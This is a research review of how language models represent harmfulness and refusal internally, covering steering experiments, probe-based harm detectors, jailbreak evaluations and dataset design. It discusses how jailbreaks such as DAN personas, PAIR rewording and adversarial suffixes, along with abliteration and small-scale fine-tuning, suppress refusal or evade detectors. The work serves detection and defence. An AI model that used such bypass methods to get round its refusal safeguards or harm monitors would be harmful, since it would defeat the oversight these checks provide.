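These results fit two explanations. The harmfulness direction may make the model represent the request as harmful, which then often leads it to refuse. Or it may just be a less effective refusal direction. Telling these explanations apart requires a task where the expected answer to a harmful request doesn't look like a refusal.

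### The reply inversion test

The reply inversion test places a request inside a longer prompt, with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Refusals often contain negative words, but here "No" means the request is harmless. A direction that makes requests register as harmful should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that promotes refusal-like wording should push it towards "No".

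Zhao and colleagues report these results for Qwen2, and similar ones for the other models and for other wordings of the question:

| Request | Usual answer | Steering | Answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Add refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | Subtract refusal direction | Tends to become affirmative |
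| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract refusal direction | Stays affirmative |

If adding the refusal direction leaves the answer at "No", that is weak evidence by itself, because a direction with no effect would give the same result. The third row is stronger evidence. If the refusal direction represented harm, subtracting it from a harmless request should leave the answer at "No", but the answer tends to become affirmative.

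The harmfulness direction can't simply be a push towards affirmative words either. On ordinary requests, the same direction makes the model refuse.

The test is less informative about what the refusal direction represents, because a model that answers "No" has answered the question rather than declined it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly carries surface-level refusal signals. That doesn't fit well with an earlier check by Arditi and colleagues, who found that Llama-3 8B could still repeat a stock refusal sentence after they erased the direction. Perhaps the direction makes negative or declining replies more likely but isn't needed to produce the words.

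### A detector built on the harmfulness score

If activations at the end of a request track harm even when the model responds wrongly, they should be useful for detecting harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a detector they call Latent Guard, which runs before the model starts its reply. It computes the cosine score at the last token of the request, averages it over all layers and classifies the request as harmful if the result is positive. The team used 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the average harmful and harmless activations that the score needs.

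They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a later version of Meta's safety classifier. Each chat model's test set consisted of prompts that the model had handled wrongly. Three groups of these prompts were jailbreaks, which an attacker has altered to make the model comply with a harmful request. Each cell below gives Latent Guard's accuracy in percent, with Llama Guard's in parentheses.

| Test prompts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
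|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: adversarial suffix | 100.0 (100.0) | 91.0 (99.2) | 100.0 (97.8) |
| Jailbreak: persuasive rewording | 41.6 (0.0) | 65.0 (6.8) | 75.0 (17.8) |
| Jailbreak: surrounding template | 100.0 (76.0) | 100.0 (50.0) | 53.5 (91.4) |
| Harmful but answered | 93.9 (45.5) | 59.3 (37.3) | 54.6 (59.4) |
| Harmless but refused | 100.0 (84.4) | 78.5 (50.0) | 91.6 (50.0) |

Latent Guard does better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, ties in one and does worse in three. Each row contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a detector that labelled everything harmful would score 100% on the first four rows and 0% on the last. Latent Guard also does well on refused harmless prompts, so it isn't just biased towards labelling prompts harmful.

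The row for answered harmful requests also tests the claim that models represent such requests as harmful even when they answer them. In Llama-2, 94% of the prompts fall on the harmful side of the zero threshold, but in Llama-3 and Qwen2, over 40% fall on the harmless side. Those two models may therefore have answered many of the requests because they did not represent them as harmful, which the group averages in the clustering experiment would hide. The threshold could also be misplaced, and the team acknowledges that the best value may not be zero.

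Persuasive rewording produces the same kind of failure. It sometimes makes the harmfulness score negative, while the other two types of jailbreak usually make the refusal score negative and sometimes leave the harmfulness score high.

Latent Guard can also fail on prompts unlike those used to build it, and adding more varied harmful examples improved its accuracy. One likely reason is that harm doesn't have a single direction. When Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of risk, the harmfulness directions varied more than the refusal directions did. "The harmfulness direction" is therefore an average that depends on the mix of harmful prompts and the extraction method.

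The team also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples to accept harmful requests. The models began accepting new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. This shows that a model's behaviour can change with little change in how its activations represent harm. The result doesn't distinguish harmfulness from refusal, though, because the paper reports similar results for the refusal representation.

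### From different positions to different concepts

Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different tokens, so the cosine between them could be low even if both represent the same concept. Attention moves information between tokens through linear maps, which can change its direction. If information about harm lies along $u$ at the end of the request and attention copies it to the template token as $Mu$, the angle between $u$ and $Mu$ could be anything, depending on $M$.

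*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements that help test this explanation. It computes both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position. In Llama-3.1 8B, the cosine between the directions peaks around layer 12 of 32, then drops through layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5 7B, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers and rises sharply in the last one. A single cosine for a whole model, such as Llama-2's 0.1, can hide this kind of variation across layers.

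The team also derived directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's reply. For harmfulness, it subtracted the average for benign replies from the average for harmful ones. For refusal, it subtracted the average for harmful replies from the average for refusals. If harm and refusal are separate concepts with stable directions, each direction should match the reply direction for its own concept better than the reply direction for the other.

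In Llama at layer 27, the two harmfulness directions align with each other, and so do the two refusal directions. The harmfulness directions are nearly at right angles to the refusal directions.

Qwen shows a different pattern. At layer 12, the cosine between the prompt and reply versions of the harmfulness direction is 0.19, and for the refusal direction it is 0.10. At layer 27, both are about 0.3, but the harmfulness and refusal directions within the reply have a cosine of 0.69. The directions for two supposedly different concepts at one position are therefore more alike there than the directions for one concept at two positions. So a cosine of 0.1 between directions from different positions is not enough to show that they represent different concepts.

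Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma-2 9B, bringing the total to five model families. They report that directions from the request and the template separate most cleanly in Llama and Gemma and overlap more in Mistral and Qwen, though their low cosines for Qwen seem inconsistent with that description. They chose the layers for this comparison partly because the directions are well separated there, so the result shows that such layers exist in each family, but not how typical they are.

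In GPT-OSS 20B, by contrast, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found the two directions almost identical on prompt activations. How much the directions differ evidently depends a lot on the model and on how researchers define them.

Prompts that activate one direction without the other are more persuasive evidence that the two are distinct than the angle between them. In Llama-3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found both combinations among successful jailbreaks. DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted persona, suppresses the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal high. PAIR, which uses another language model to reword the request, suppresses the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stays active. A single underlying quantity couldn't easily produce both patterns. The split is less clear in Qwen, where both attacks have moderate to high projections on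 the two directions.

The model complied with these PAIR jailbreaks even though its activations at layer 27 pointed towards refusal. Either refusal also requires a harmfulness signal, or the projection onto the refusal direction at that layer and token doesn't determine the reply.

Another way to rule out token position as the explanation is to compare harmful and harmless prompts at the same token when the model refuses both. Zhao and colleagues cite a result of this kind from *COSMIC* (Siu et al., 2025). At the last template token, the direction separating the two groups may not cause refusal effectively. This direction should mainly reflect harm, since the model refuses both groups. If its effect is weak, that suggests the usual direction at that token causes refusal because it captures the difference between refusing and answering.

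Together with the reply inversion test, this is reasonable evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separable signals in the models tested so far. The angle between the two directions adds little further evidence.

Chua and colleagues also tried training models to link the two signals. Their method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, rewards the model for having both active on harmful prompts and neither active on harmless ones. It also includes ordinary refusal training, so the relevant comparison is with a version without the coupling. On three kinds of jailbreak, coupling reduced the average harmfulness rating of replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.233 to 0.120 in Llama-3.1 8B and from 0.400 to 0.173 in Qwen2.5 7B. This suggests that a weak link between the signals contributes to successful jailbreaks, but the training also changes the model in other ways, so the result doesn't show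 that the weak link was the only cause.

### Reading harm in attention, writing refusal in MLPs

If harm and refusal are separate signals, some part of the network has to turn one into the other. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for that process in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers examined what attention and the MLP each add to the residual stream, rather than only the total.

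To measure harm, they trained linear probes on each addition and calculated the AUROC. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into scores $z$ for the next token, and compared a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal tokens with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance tokens:

$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

The change in this value from just before an addition to just after it measures how much the addition favours refusal. The team defines harm-selective refusal writing as the average change on harmful prompts minus the average change on harmless ones.

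In all 36 base and chat models, probes detect harm better from attention than from the MLPs, on average over layers. The gap is widest in the early layers. In all 18 chat models, however, the MLPs contribute more than attention to the refusal direction. Chat training increased this MLP contribution in every base-chat pair but didn't systematically improve harm detection by the probes. This suggests that the harm information was largely in place before the models learned to refuse, which agrees with the evidence from base models in the thirteen-model study.

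Refusal writing is also concentrated near the end of the network in chat models, where the last quarter of the layers accounts for a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive writing, compared with 23% in base models. This concentration depends on the prompt format. When Weng and colleagues gave six pairs of base and chat models identical text without a chat template, total MLP writing was still higher in the chat model in all six pairs, but the share from the last quarter was higher in only two.

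The team tested for causal effects by patching, or copying an internal value from one run of the model into another. For each of 100 matched pairs of prompts, they took what attention added at selected layers on the harmful prompt and inserted it while the model processed the harmless one. They then repeated the test while restoring what the MLPs in later layers had originally added.

| Model (no written reasoning) | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts | With attention from harmful prompts | With later MLPs restored |
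|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, information from attention causes extra refusals, and most of the effect passes through later MLPs. Restoring attention at the same later layers blocked less of the shift in the refusal score than restoring MLPs did. The exact choice of MLP layers matters less in some models. In Gemma-4, restoring a random set of later MLPs blocked 74% to 84% of the shift, compared with 82% to 87% for the selected set. Patching had no effect on refusals in Qwen3.5 9B, so this route from harm to refusal may not be general.

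In six Qwen models that can reason in writing before answering, the harmfulness and refusal signals differed in timing. Harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. The MLPs added little to the refusal signal during the reasoning and much more just before the answer began. The same jump occurred with reasoning switched off.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmless requests look harmless at the end of the request even when the model refuses them. Weng and colleagues' results complicate this account of over-refusal, because refused XSTest questions had higher harm scores than answered ones, though still lower than those of typical harmful requests. Both could be right if a refused question looks slightly harmful but remains closer to the harmless group.

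The higher scores could also result from where Weng and colleagues measured harm, which was at the end of the whole prompt. Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal at that position. The probes were trained on harmful and harmless prompts, so in chat models they could have picked up signs of refusal as well as harm. Base models are less prone to this problem because they haven't had refusal training, and attention scores higher in them too.

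The two 2026 studies also have conflicting results for PAIR. Chua and colleagues found a suppressed harmfulness signal and an active refusal signal in Llama-3.1 8B. Weng and colleagues found that, in three chat models, PAIR leaves more of the harm signal than some other attacks, but refusal writing is weak. They used different layers, positions and measures, which may explain the conflict. Until someone runs both methods on the same prompts and models, anyone claiming that a jailbreak "hides the harm" or "blocks the refusal" should specify how harmfulness and refusal were measured.

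### Testing the separation at other sizes

Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiments on three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They say it remains unclear how larger models encode harmfulness and refusal, and that their findings may not generalise to those models.

Chua and colleagues come closest to a comparison by size, with Llama-3.1 at 8B and 70B. They gave each layer a score that multiplies four quantities:

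$$\text{score} = \sigma_p \cdot \sigma_r \cdot c_h \cdot c_r.$$

$\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_r$ measure how far harmfulness and refusal are separated in the prompt and in the reply, respectively. $c_h$ and $c_r$ measure how well each concept's direction in the prompt matches its direction in the reply. The scores of the 8B and 70B models overlap when plotted against relative depth.

This is evidence that the overall arrangement is similar at both sizes, but it doesn't show that the angle between harmfulness and refusal stays the same. If the other two factors are equal, a layer with $\sigma_p = 0.9$ and $c_h = 0.5$ has the same score as one with $\sigma_p = 0.5$ and $c_h = 0.9$, although harmfulness and refusal are much further apart in the prompt when $\sigma_p = 0.9$.

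The coupling method also lowered the average harmfulness rating across four kinds of jailbreak in larger models, from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama-3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen2.5 72B. The results at these sizes don't include a version without coupling, so ordinary refusal training could account for some or most of the improvement.

Weng and colleagues covered more sizes, with three from each of six model lines, such as Gemma-2 at 2B, 9B and 27B. They found the division between attention and MLPs across this range, but their main results combine all 18 pairs and so don't show whether it becomes sharper or weaker in larger models.

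A full comparison would repeat the tests at each model size on prompts the model mishandles, which are harmful requests it answers and harmless requests it refuses. Larger models may refuse too few harmless requests for this. In Chua and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1 refused 10.9% of XSTest's safe questions at 8B and 4.8% at 70B. Qwen2.5 refused 9.1% at 7B and 0.4% at 72B, or about one question of 250. Jailbreaks would still provide harmful requests that large models answer. To find enough refused harmless requests, researchers would need a much larger or harder set of questions, and they would have to test the small models on the same set for a fair comparison.

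## What it means to say that harm is linearly separable

Researchers often call harm "linearly separable" when a linear probe scores well. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained probes on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and got AUROCs above 0.9. They concluded that harmful intent is largely linearly separable before the model writes its first token.

Strictly, two sets of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary can completely divide one set from the other. Probes rarely achieve this on unfamiliar prompts, so in practice separability refers to how well a linear boundary sorts prompts that were not used to fit it.

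### Why training prompts prove nothing

A probe can always separate its own training prompts if there are few enough of them. The study of thirteen chat models used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, or 256 activations per layer and token. Suppose each activation has 4,096 entries, a common width for 8B models. A perfect fit needs weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$w^\top x_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 256,$$

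where $y_i$ is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. These are 256 equations in 4,097 unknowns. They have a solution for any labels at all, provided the points are in general position, meaning that no point lies in the flat space that passes through the others. The same 256 prompts would separate just as perfectly if someone had labelled them by tossing a coin.

The largest number of points that a linear probe can separate under every possible labelling depends on the width of the activations. In a plane, a line can split three points in every possible way unless they lie on one line, but with four points some labellings are impossible. In $d$ dimensions, the limit is $d + 1$ points, which is 897 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, whose activations have 896 entries, and 3,585 for Qwen2.5 7B. With 2,000 randomly labelled training prompts, a probe could therefore fit the 7B model's activations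 perfectly but would almost certainly make mistakes on the 0.5B model's. Separability would seem to improve with model size even though the labels were random.

Held-out prompts remove this advantage, because weights that fit random labels should do no better than chance on new prompts. Maruyama and Pace checked this on Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published training snapshots. They shuffled the labels of the training prompts twenty times, computed a difference in means each time and tested it on held-out prompts with the correct labels. The average AUROC was 0.512.

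Individual runs still varied widely in the later snapshots. A random split usually puts slightly more harmful prompts in one group than in the other, and when harmful and harmless activations lie far apart, this imbalance can point the direction towards harm or away from it. A single run with random labels can therefore appear to find a harm direction by chance. Maruyama and Pace published their work as a forum post, which LessWrong's automatic filter rejected under a rule against machine-written text, so their numbers deserve less weight than those from the papers below.

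### AUROC and its ceiling

A probe gives each prompt a score, and AUROC is the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher score. If three harmful prompts score 5, 3 and 2, and three harmless ones score 4, 1 and 0, the harmful prompt scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

Researchers also report the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, because a filter needs a threshold and AUROC does not involve one. They set the threshold so that only 1 in 100 harmless prompts scores above it, then measure the share of harmful prompts that score above it.

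To see how the two measures behave, suppose that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, with their means $g$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has mean $g$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The threshold for 1% false positives lies 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. So

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{true-positive rate} = \Phi(g - 2.33),$$

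where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Gap between means (standard deviations) | AUROC | Probe error (1 − AUROC) | Harmful prompts detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.079 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.0023 | 95% |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 99.99% |

Widening the gap from 2 to 4 raises AUROC by almost 0.08, but widening it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.002. A test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts has 10,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. About 23 of these pairs would be in the wrong order at a gap of 4, and usually none at a gap of 6. On an easy set of prompts, a plot of AUROC against model size will flatten near 1 even if the separation keeps growing.

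A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most harmful prompts when few false positives are allowed. Under the same assumptions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 detects only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score drops by 10, AUROC stays the same, but a filter with a fixed threshold may no longer flag anything.

### Harmful words and harmful requests

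Even a held-out score near 1 may mostly reflect something other than harm, because harmful and harmless prompt sets differ in other ways. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and hardly any Alpaca instruction does. A classifier that used only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99.

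A classifier can separate harmful from harmless prompts nearly as well using only their words. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on word counts weighted by each word's rarity, without using a language model. It separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992.

A probe on a language model's activations could rely on the same cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested for this in seven chat models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4B to 72B parameters. Their probes, which read the last token at the last layer, were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections as the training prompts. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%.

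The probes failed on unfamiliar datasets at every model size. After training on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions, they flagged between 0.4% and 43% of AdvBench's harmful instructions.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in harmful prompts while keeping the form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, most of the false alarms disappeared. The probes had apparently learned to associate harm with the typical phrasing of harmful test prompts. They had apparently learned to associate it with alarming words too, since they flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which contain such words.

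The collapse on AdvBench may partly be a threshold problem. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, which would fall if all the scores in a new collection were lower, even if harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones. The activations may also contain more than a probe learns from these particular training sets. If every harmful prompt in training has a form that sets it apart from the harmless ones, the probe can separate the two groups by that form alone.

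Maruyama and Pace show that harmful and harmless prompts can be linearly separable even when a language model has learned almost nothing. For each of seven categories of harm, they took the difference in means between harmful prompts and Alpaca instructions in 39 snapshots of Olmo 3 7B. AUROC was already around 0.9 or higher close to random initialisation. Even a randomly initialised model gives each word its own vector, so a weighted sum of the activation's entries can act as a crude word counter.

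When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, AUROC in the early snapshots dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. On prompts from Wang and colleagues whose harmless versions kept the original form, AUROC started between about 0.5 and 0.7 and rose with training. So the trained model contains information about harm that a randomly initialized model lacks, but the standard test barely shows the difference.

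### Twelve small models and an extension to 9B

Llorente-Saguer's main study covers twelve models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. It includes three from each of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families: a base model, its chat version and an "abliterated" version. An abliterated model is a chat model with the refusal direction removed from its weights, so that it no longer refuses.

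Base models have no chat template, so Llorente-Saguer gave all twelve models the bare prompt, without its final punctuation. Max-pooling then reduced each prompt's activations to a single vector by taking the highest value of each entry over all the prompt's tokens. The first direction was the difference between the mean vectors of 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. Llorente-Saguer obtained a second direction by adjusting the first to increase a smooth approximation of AUROC on the same prompts, and used another 50 prompts of each kind to choose the layer.

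The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. Some came from AdvBench and Alpaca, and the rest came from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest, which were not used in the fitting. For comparison, Llorente-Saguer ran three safety classifiers and Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' detector.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, average of 12 models | 0.975 | 70.6% |
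| Optimised direction, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% |

The two directions differ by 0.007 in AUROC but by 9 percentage points in detection rate. The probe with an AUROC of 0.982 still misses a fifth of the harmful prompts at the false-positive rate used here. The detection rates are less precise than the AUROCs because only seven or eight harmless prompts lie above the threshold. For one Qwen2.5 model, the detection rate is 72%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 84%.

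On AdvBench against Alpaca, the optimised direction averages 0.992, but Lee and colleagues' word counts do equally well, so this result doesn't show how much of the separation is due to harm and how much to vocabulary. The unfamiliar collections provide better evidence. HarmBench prompts score above Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of 0.961, and above XSTest's safe questions with an AUROC of 0.979.

XSTest is the easier comparison, which is odd because its questions contain alarming words by design. The probe may benefit from sentence form, since XSTest is mostly questions while AdvBench and HarmBench are mostly commands. Llorente-Saguer's baselines include a random direction, which scores between 0.54 and 0.74, but no word-count classifier, so the contribution of wording is unknown.

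The extension repeats the analysis on Qwen3.5 at 2B, 4B and 9B. With the difference in means, the chat models' AUROC rises from 0.987 at 0.8B to 0.993 at 2B, 0.994 at 4B and 0.995 at 9B. The gap to a perfect score of 1 therefore shrinks by more than half, from 0.013 to 0.005. The base models do not improve steadily, with AUROCs of 0.987, 0.986, 0.979 and 0.992 at the same four sizes.

The choice of layer changes the AUROC by more than any of these differences. The 0.8B chat model has an AUROC of 0.987 at the layer that worked best for its base version, but 0.964 at the layer chosen for the chat model itself. That gap of 0.023 is larger than the 0.008 between the smallest chat model and the largest.

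In an earlier paper, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fit a detector without using harmful examples. The method finds the direction along which the last-token activations of 200 safe prompts vary most, then flags a new prompt if its activation makes an unusual angle with that direction. In six models of 0.5B and 0.8B parameters, the detector separated AdvBench from Alpaca with AUROCs of 0.937 to 0.964, and AdvBench from XSTest perfectly.

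Perfect scores in such small models are suspicious. If the prompts kept their final punctuation, the last token alone would have been enough to classify most of them. In the main study, which removed punctuation and used max-pooling, a similar angle-based method scored only 0.51 to 0.77. The earlier paper also picked each model's layer by its AUROC on the test prompts, which makes the detector look somewhat better than it would on new data. Scores varied by less than 0.08 across layers, so this choice can't explain the whole result.

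### Readable before refusal training

Lee and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-2 13B on the same 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. All the prompts came from one collection, which makes the harmful and harmless ones harder to tell apart by their words. A classifier using only word counts still scored 0.834 to 0.846.

Across four depths, the base models had AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 and the chat models 0.946 to 0.976. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the separability to pretraining, and the base models do score well above a word-count baseline. But chat training makes a bigger difference than is apparent from the AUROCs, since the chat model's error is 42% to 57% lower than the base model's at every depth in every pair.

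Some of this improvement may come from detecting refusal rather than harm, because the probe read the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal.

Llorente-Saguer's results fit this explanation. With max-pooling over the bare prompt, the optimised direction's AUROC varied by at most 0.013 between the three versions of a model. In the earlier paper, the two base models scored 0.015 and 0.017 higher than their chat versions. But when Llorente-Saguer read the last token of the four chat models, adding the chat template raised the average detection rate from 69% to 91%. Chat training may therefore add much more information about harm at the tokens where the model is about to answer than at the tokens of the request, where it may add little.

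### Readable after refusal has gone

Abliterated models can be compared with chat models to test whether readable harm depends on the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer reports in the summary that the abliterated models' AUROC stays within 0.003 of the chat models'. The results for individual models show slightly larger gaps, up to 0.007 for the optimised direction and 0.014 for the difference in means. Harm therefore remains about as readable in a model that no longer refuses. In the earlier paper, the gaps were 0.002 and 0.005.

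This is good evidence that the probe doesn't need the refusal direction, but weaker evidence that the model still "recognises" harm. Removing one direction from the weights doesn't stop the model from processing words, so any score based on vocabulary would still work too.

In a harder test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models of 7B to 14B parameters on 100 harmful examples, after which the models refused almost nothing. They then applied a probe fitted on each original model, unchanged, to its fine-tuned version. Over 72 combinations of model, depth and training run, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, and it outperformed a word-count baseline in 67 of them.

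Those figures come from the prompts used to fit the probe, so they overstate how well it would do on new ones. On separate test prompts in Llama-3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, against 0.813 for word counts. The probe still detected harm better than vocabulary alone did, though only barely for the weakest combination.

The probe was much less useful as a filter. With its original threshold, its accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, which AUROC can't detect. When the team reset the threshold using harmless prompts, accuracy recovered in many cases but not all.

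### Is there one harm direction?

Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of extracting a direction from the four chat models, using chat-formatted prompts and the same layer for both. The first took the maximum over the tokens of the prompt, and the second took the last template token, which is also how the refusal direction is usually constructed. The two directions are 73 degrees apart on average, with a standard deviation of 7 degrees.

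The harmfulness and refusal directions both separate harmful from harmless prompts with AUROCs of about 0.99 on their own kind of activation. Each also separates the prompts on the other's kind of activation, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00.

A high AUROC doesn't identify a unique direction, because two directions at a large angle to each other can both separate harmful from harmless prompts. Suppose, in two dimensions, that harmless activations centre on (0, 0), harmful ones centre on (4, 4), and both have a standard deviation of 1 along every axis. A probe that uses only the first coordinate and a probe that uses only the second each have a gap of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998. The two probes are at right angles, yet they detect the same difference between the same prompts. A probe along the diagonal does better than either, with a gap of 5.7. So an angle of 73 degrees between two successful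 directions doesn't prove that the model has two concepts of harm.

Llorente-Saguer also erased a direction and fitted a new one to what was left. After the last-token direction was erased, a new probe on the max-pooled activations did as well as before, so the harm signal in those activations doesn't depend on that direction. But erasing the max-pooled difference in means and refitting on the same bare-prompt activations lowered average AUROC to 0.598. Llorente-Saguer takes this as evidence that the signal is concentrated along one direction.

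That conclusion is too strong, because the result follows largely from arithmetic. Erasing the difference in means moves the two training averages to the same point, so they are equal along every remaining direction. A new probe can then use only differences in the shape or spread of the two groups. This would happen whether the model originally represented harm with one feature or with fifty.

The direction also depends on the model and the prompts. It differed by 17 to 39 degrees between the base and chat versions in three model families, and by 73 degrees in Gemma-3. In the Gemma-3 chat model, the base model's direction detected only 18% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, but harm was still readable along the chat model's own direction, which detected 75%. In Olmo 3, Maruyama and Pace found that the directions for violence, financial crime and drugs stayed fairly close together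 throughout training, while the direction for privacy violations remained distinct from them.

It therefore makes sense to speak of *a* harm direction for particular prompts, tokens and layers, but calling it "the" harm direction implies more than a probe can show, as Llorente-Saguer also concludes.

### What a fair comparison of sizes needs

Most of the prompts in these studies are too easy for comparing large models. On some public sets, Wu and Wei found that a probe on Qwen2.5 7B scored close to the maximum with 32 labelled examples, which leaves a 72B model almost no room to do better. Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that is hard to tell apart from it avoids this problem. In one of Wu and Wei's pairs, the harmful prompt asks for a printer that makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one asks for a printer that makes stage money. Even in such pairs, a word that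 keeps appearing on one side can reveal the label, so Wu and Wei tracked these words and used them on the other side in later pairs.

The probe also needs enough labels to approach its best score. In the twelve models Llorente-Saguer tested, the difference in means stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, but the optimised direction was still improving at 100. With too few labels, a difference between two models' scores may reflect how many labels a probe needs to learn from their activations rather than how well it could separate the prompts with enough labels.

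When AUROC is close to 1, error on a logarithmic scale is a better measure. An increase in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the share of pairs in the wrong order, even though it looks small. The test set has to be large enough to count those few pairs reliably.

Finally, a comparison across model sizes has to use the same token position at every size and fix the rule for choosing a layer in advance. If larger models refuse harmful requests more consistently, their scores at the last template token could rise without harmfulness itself becoming easier to read.

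## How the separability of harm changes from 0.5B to 72B

Linear probes separate harmful from harmless requests better as base models grow. In the Qwen2.5 models that Wu and Wei tested, probe error (1 minus AUROC) on harmful requests falls by about a quarter with each doubling of size, from roughly 0.07 at 0.5B to 0.01 at 72B. It is less clear whether chat models follow the same trend, because the studies that cover several sizes are smaller and their results conflict.

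### Twenty base models and up to a million labels

Wu and Wei probed 20 base models from five families: seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B, four each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, three of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3. They trained every probe at ten label counts, from 32 to a million, with three random draws at each count. Each dataset had a fixed, held-out test set of 36,000 examples.

Varying the number of labeled examples shows whether a probe does badly because the activations don't separate the classes or because it had too few examples. Public datasets are too small or too easy for this. On 14 of them, a classifier that only counted words had AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00.

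The team therefore built six datasets, one for each of these tasks:

- Truth: is a short factual statement false?
- Sycophancy: does the assistant agree with a false claim by the user?
- Policy violation: does a piece of content break the rule shown with it?
- General harm: does a request ask for something harmful?
- Jailbreak: is a request harmful when it sits inside text that pushes the model to comply, or in a simple cipher?
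- Prompt injection: is a request harmful when it arrives inside data that an AI agent reads, such as an e-mail?

They used two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a linear probe on one layer, at the last template token. The other, CC++, scores every token with a weighted sum of activations from all layers, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. In Qwen2.5 7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352. Taking the highest score is not a linear operation, so a low CC++ error doesn't strictly show that a flat boundary separates the activations of any one token.

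### How a harmful request gets a harmless twin

The general-harm dataset starts from 31 public collections of harmful requests. For each request, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a version that a real person might type, then a harmless version that kept as many of the words as possible. For example, a request about how to make counterfeit money became a harmful request about printing twenty-pound notes and a harmless one about printing stage money. The median pair differs by seven words.

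To keep single words from revealing the label, a program counted how many pairs had each word only on the harmful side and how many had it only on the harmless side. When the two counts differed by 30, later pairs had to use the word on the side with the lower count. Some pairs have the word on both sides. In one, the harmful line asks how people get cash out of an account they do not own, and the harmless line asks about an account they jointly own.

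This only partly worked. When the writing was finished, pairs with "never" only on the harmful side outnumbered pairs with it only on the harmless side by 13,896. Later edits reduced the difference to 7,377.

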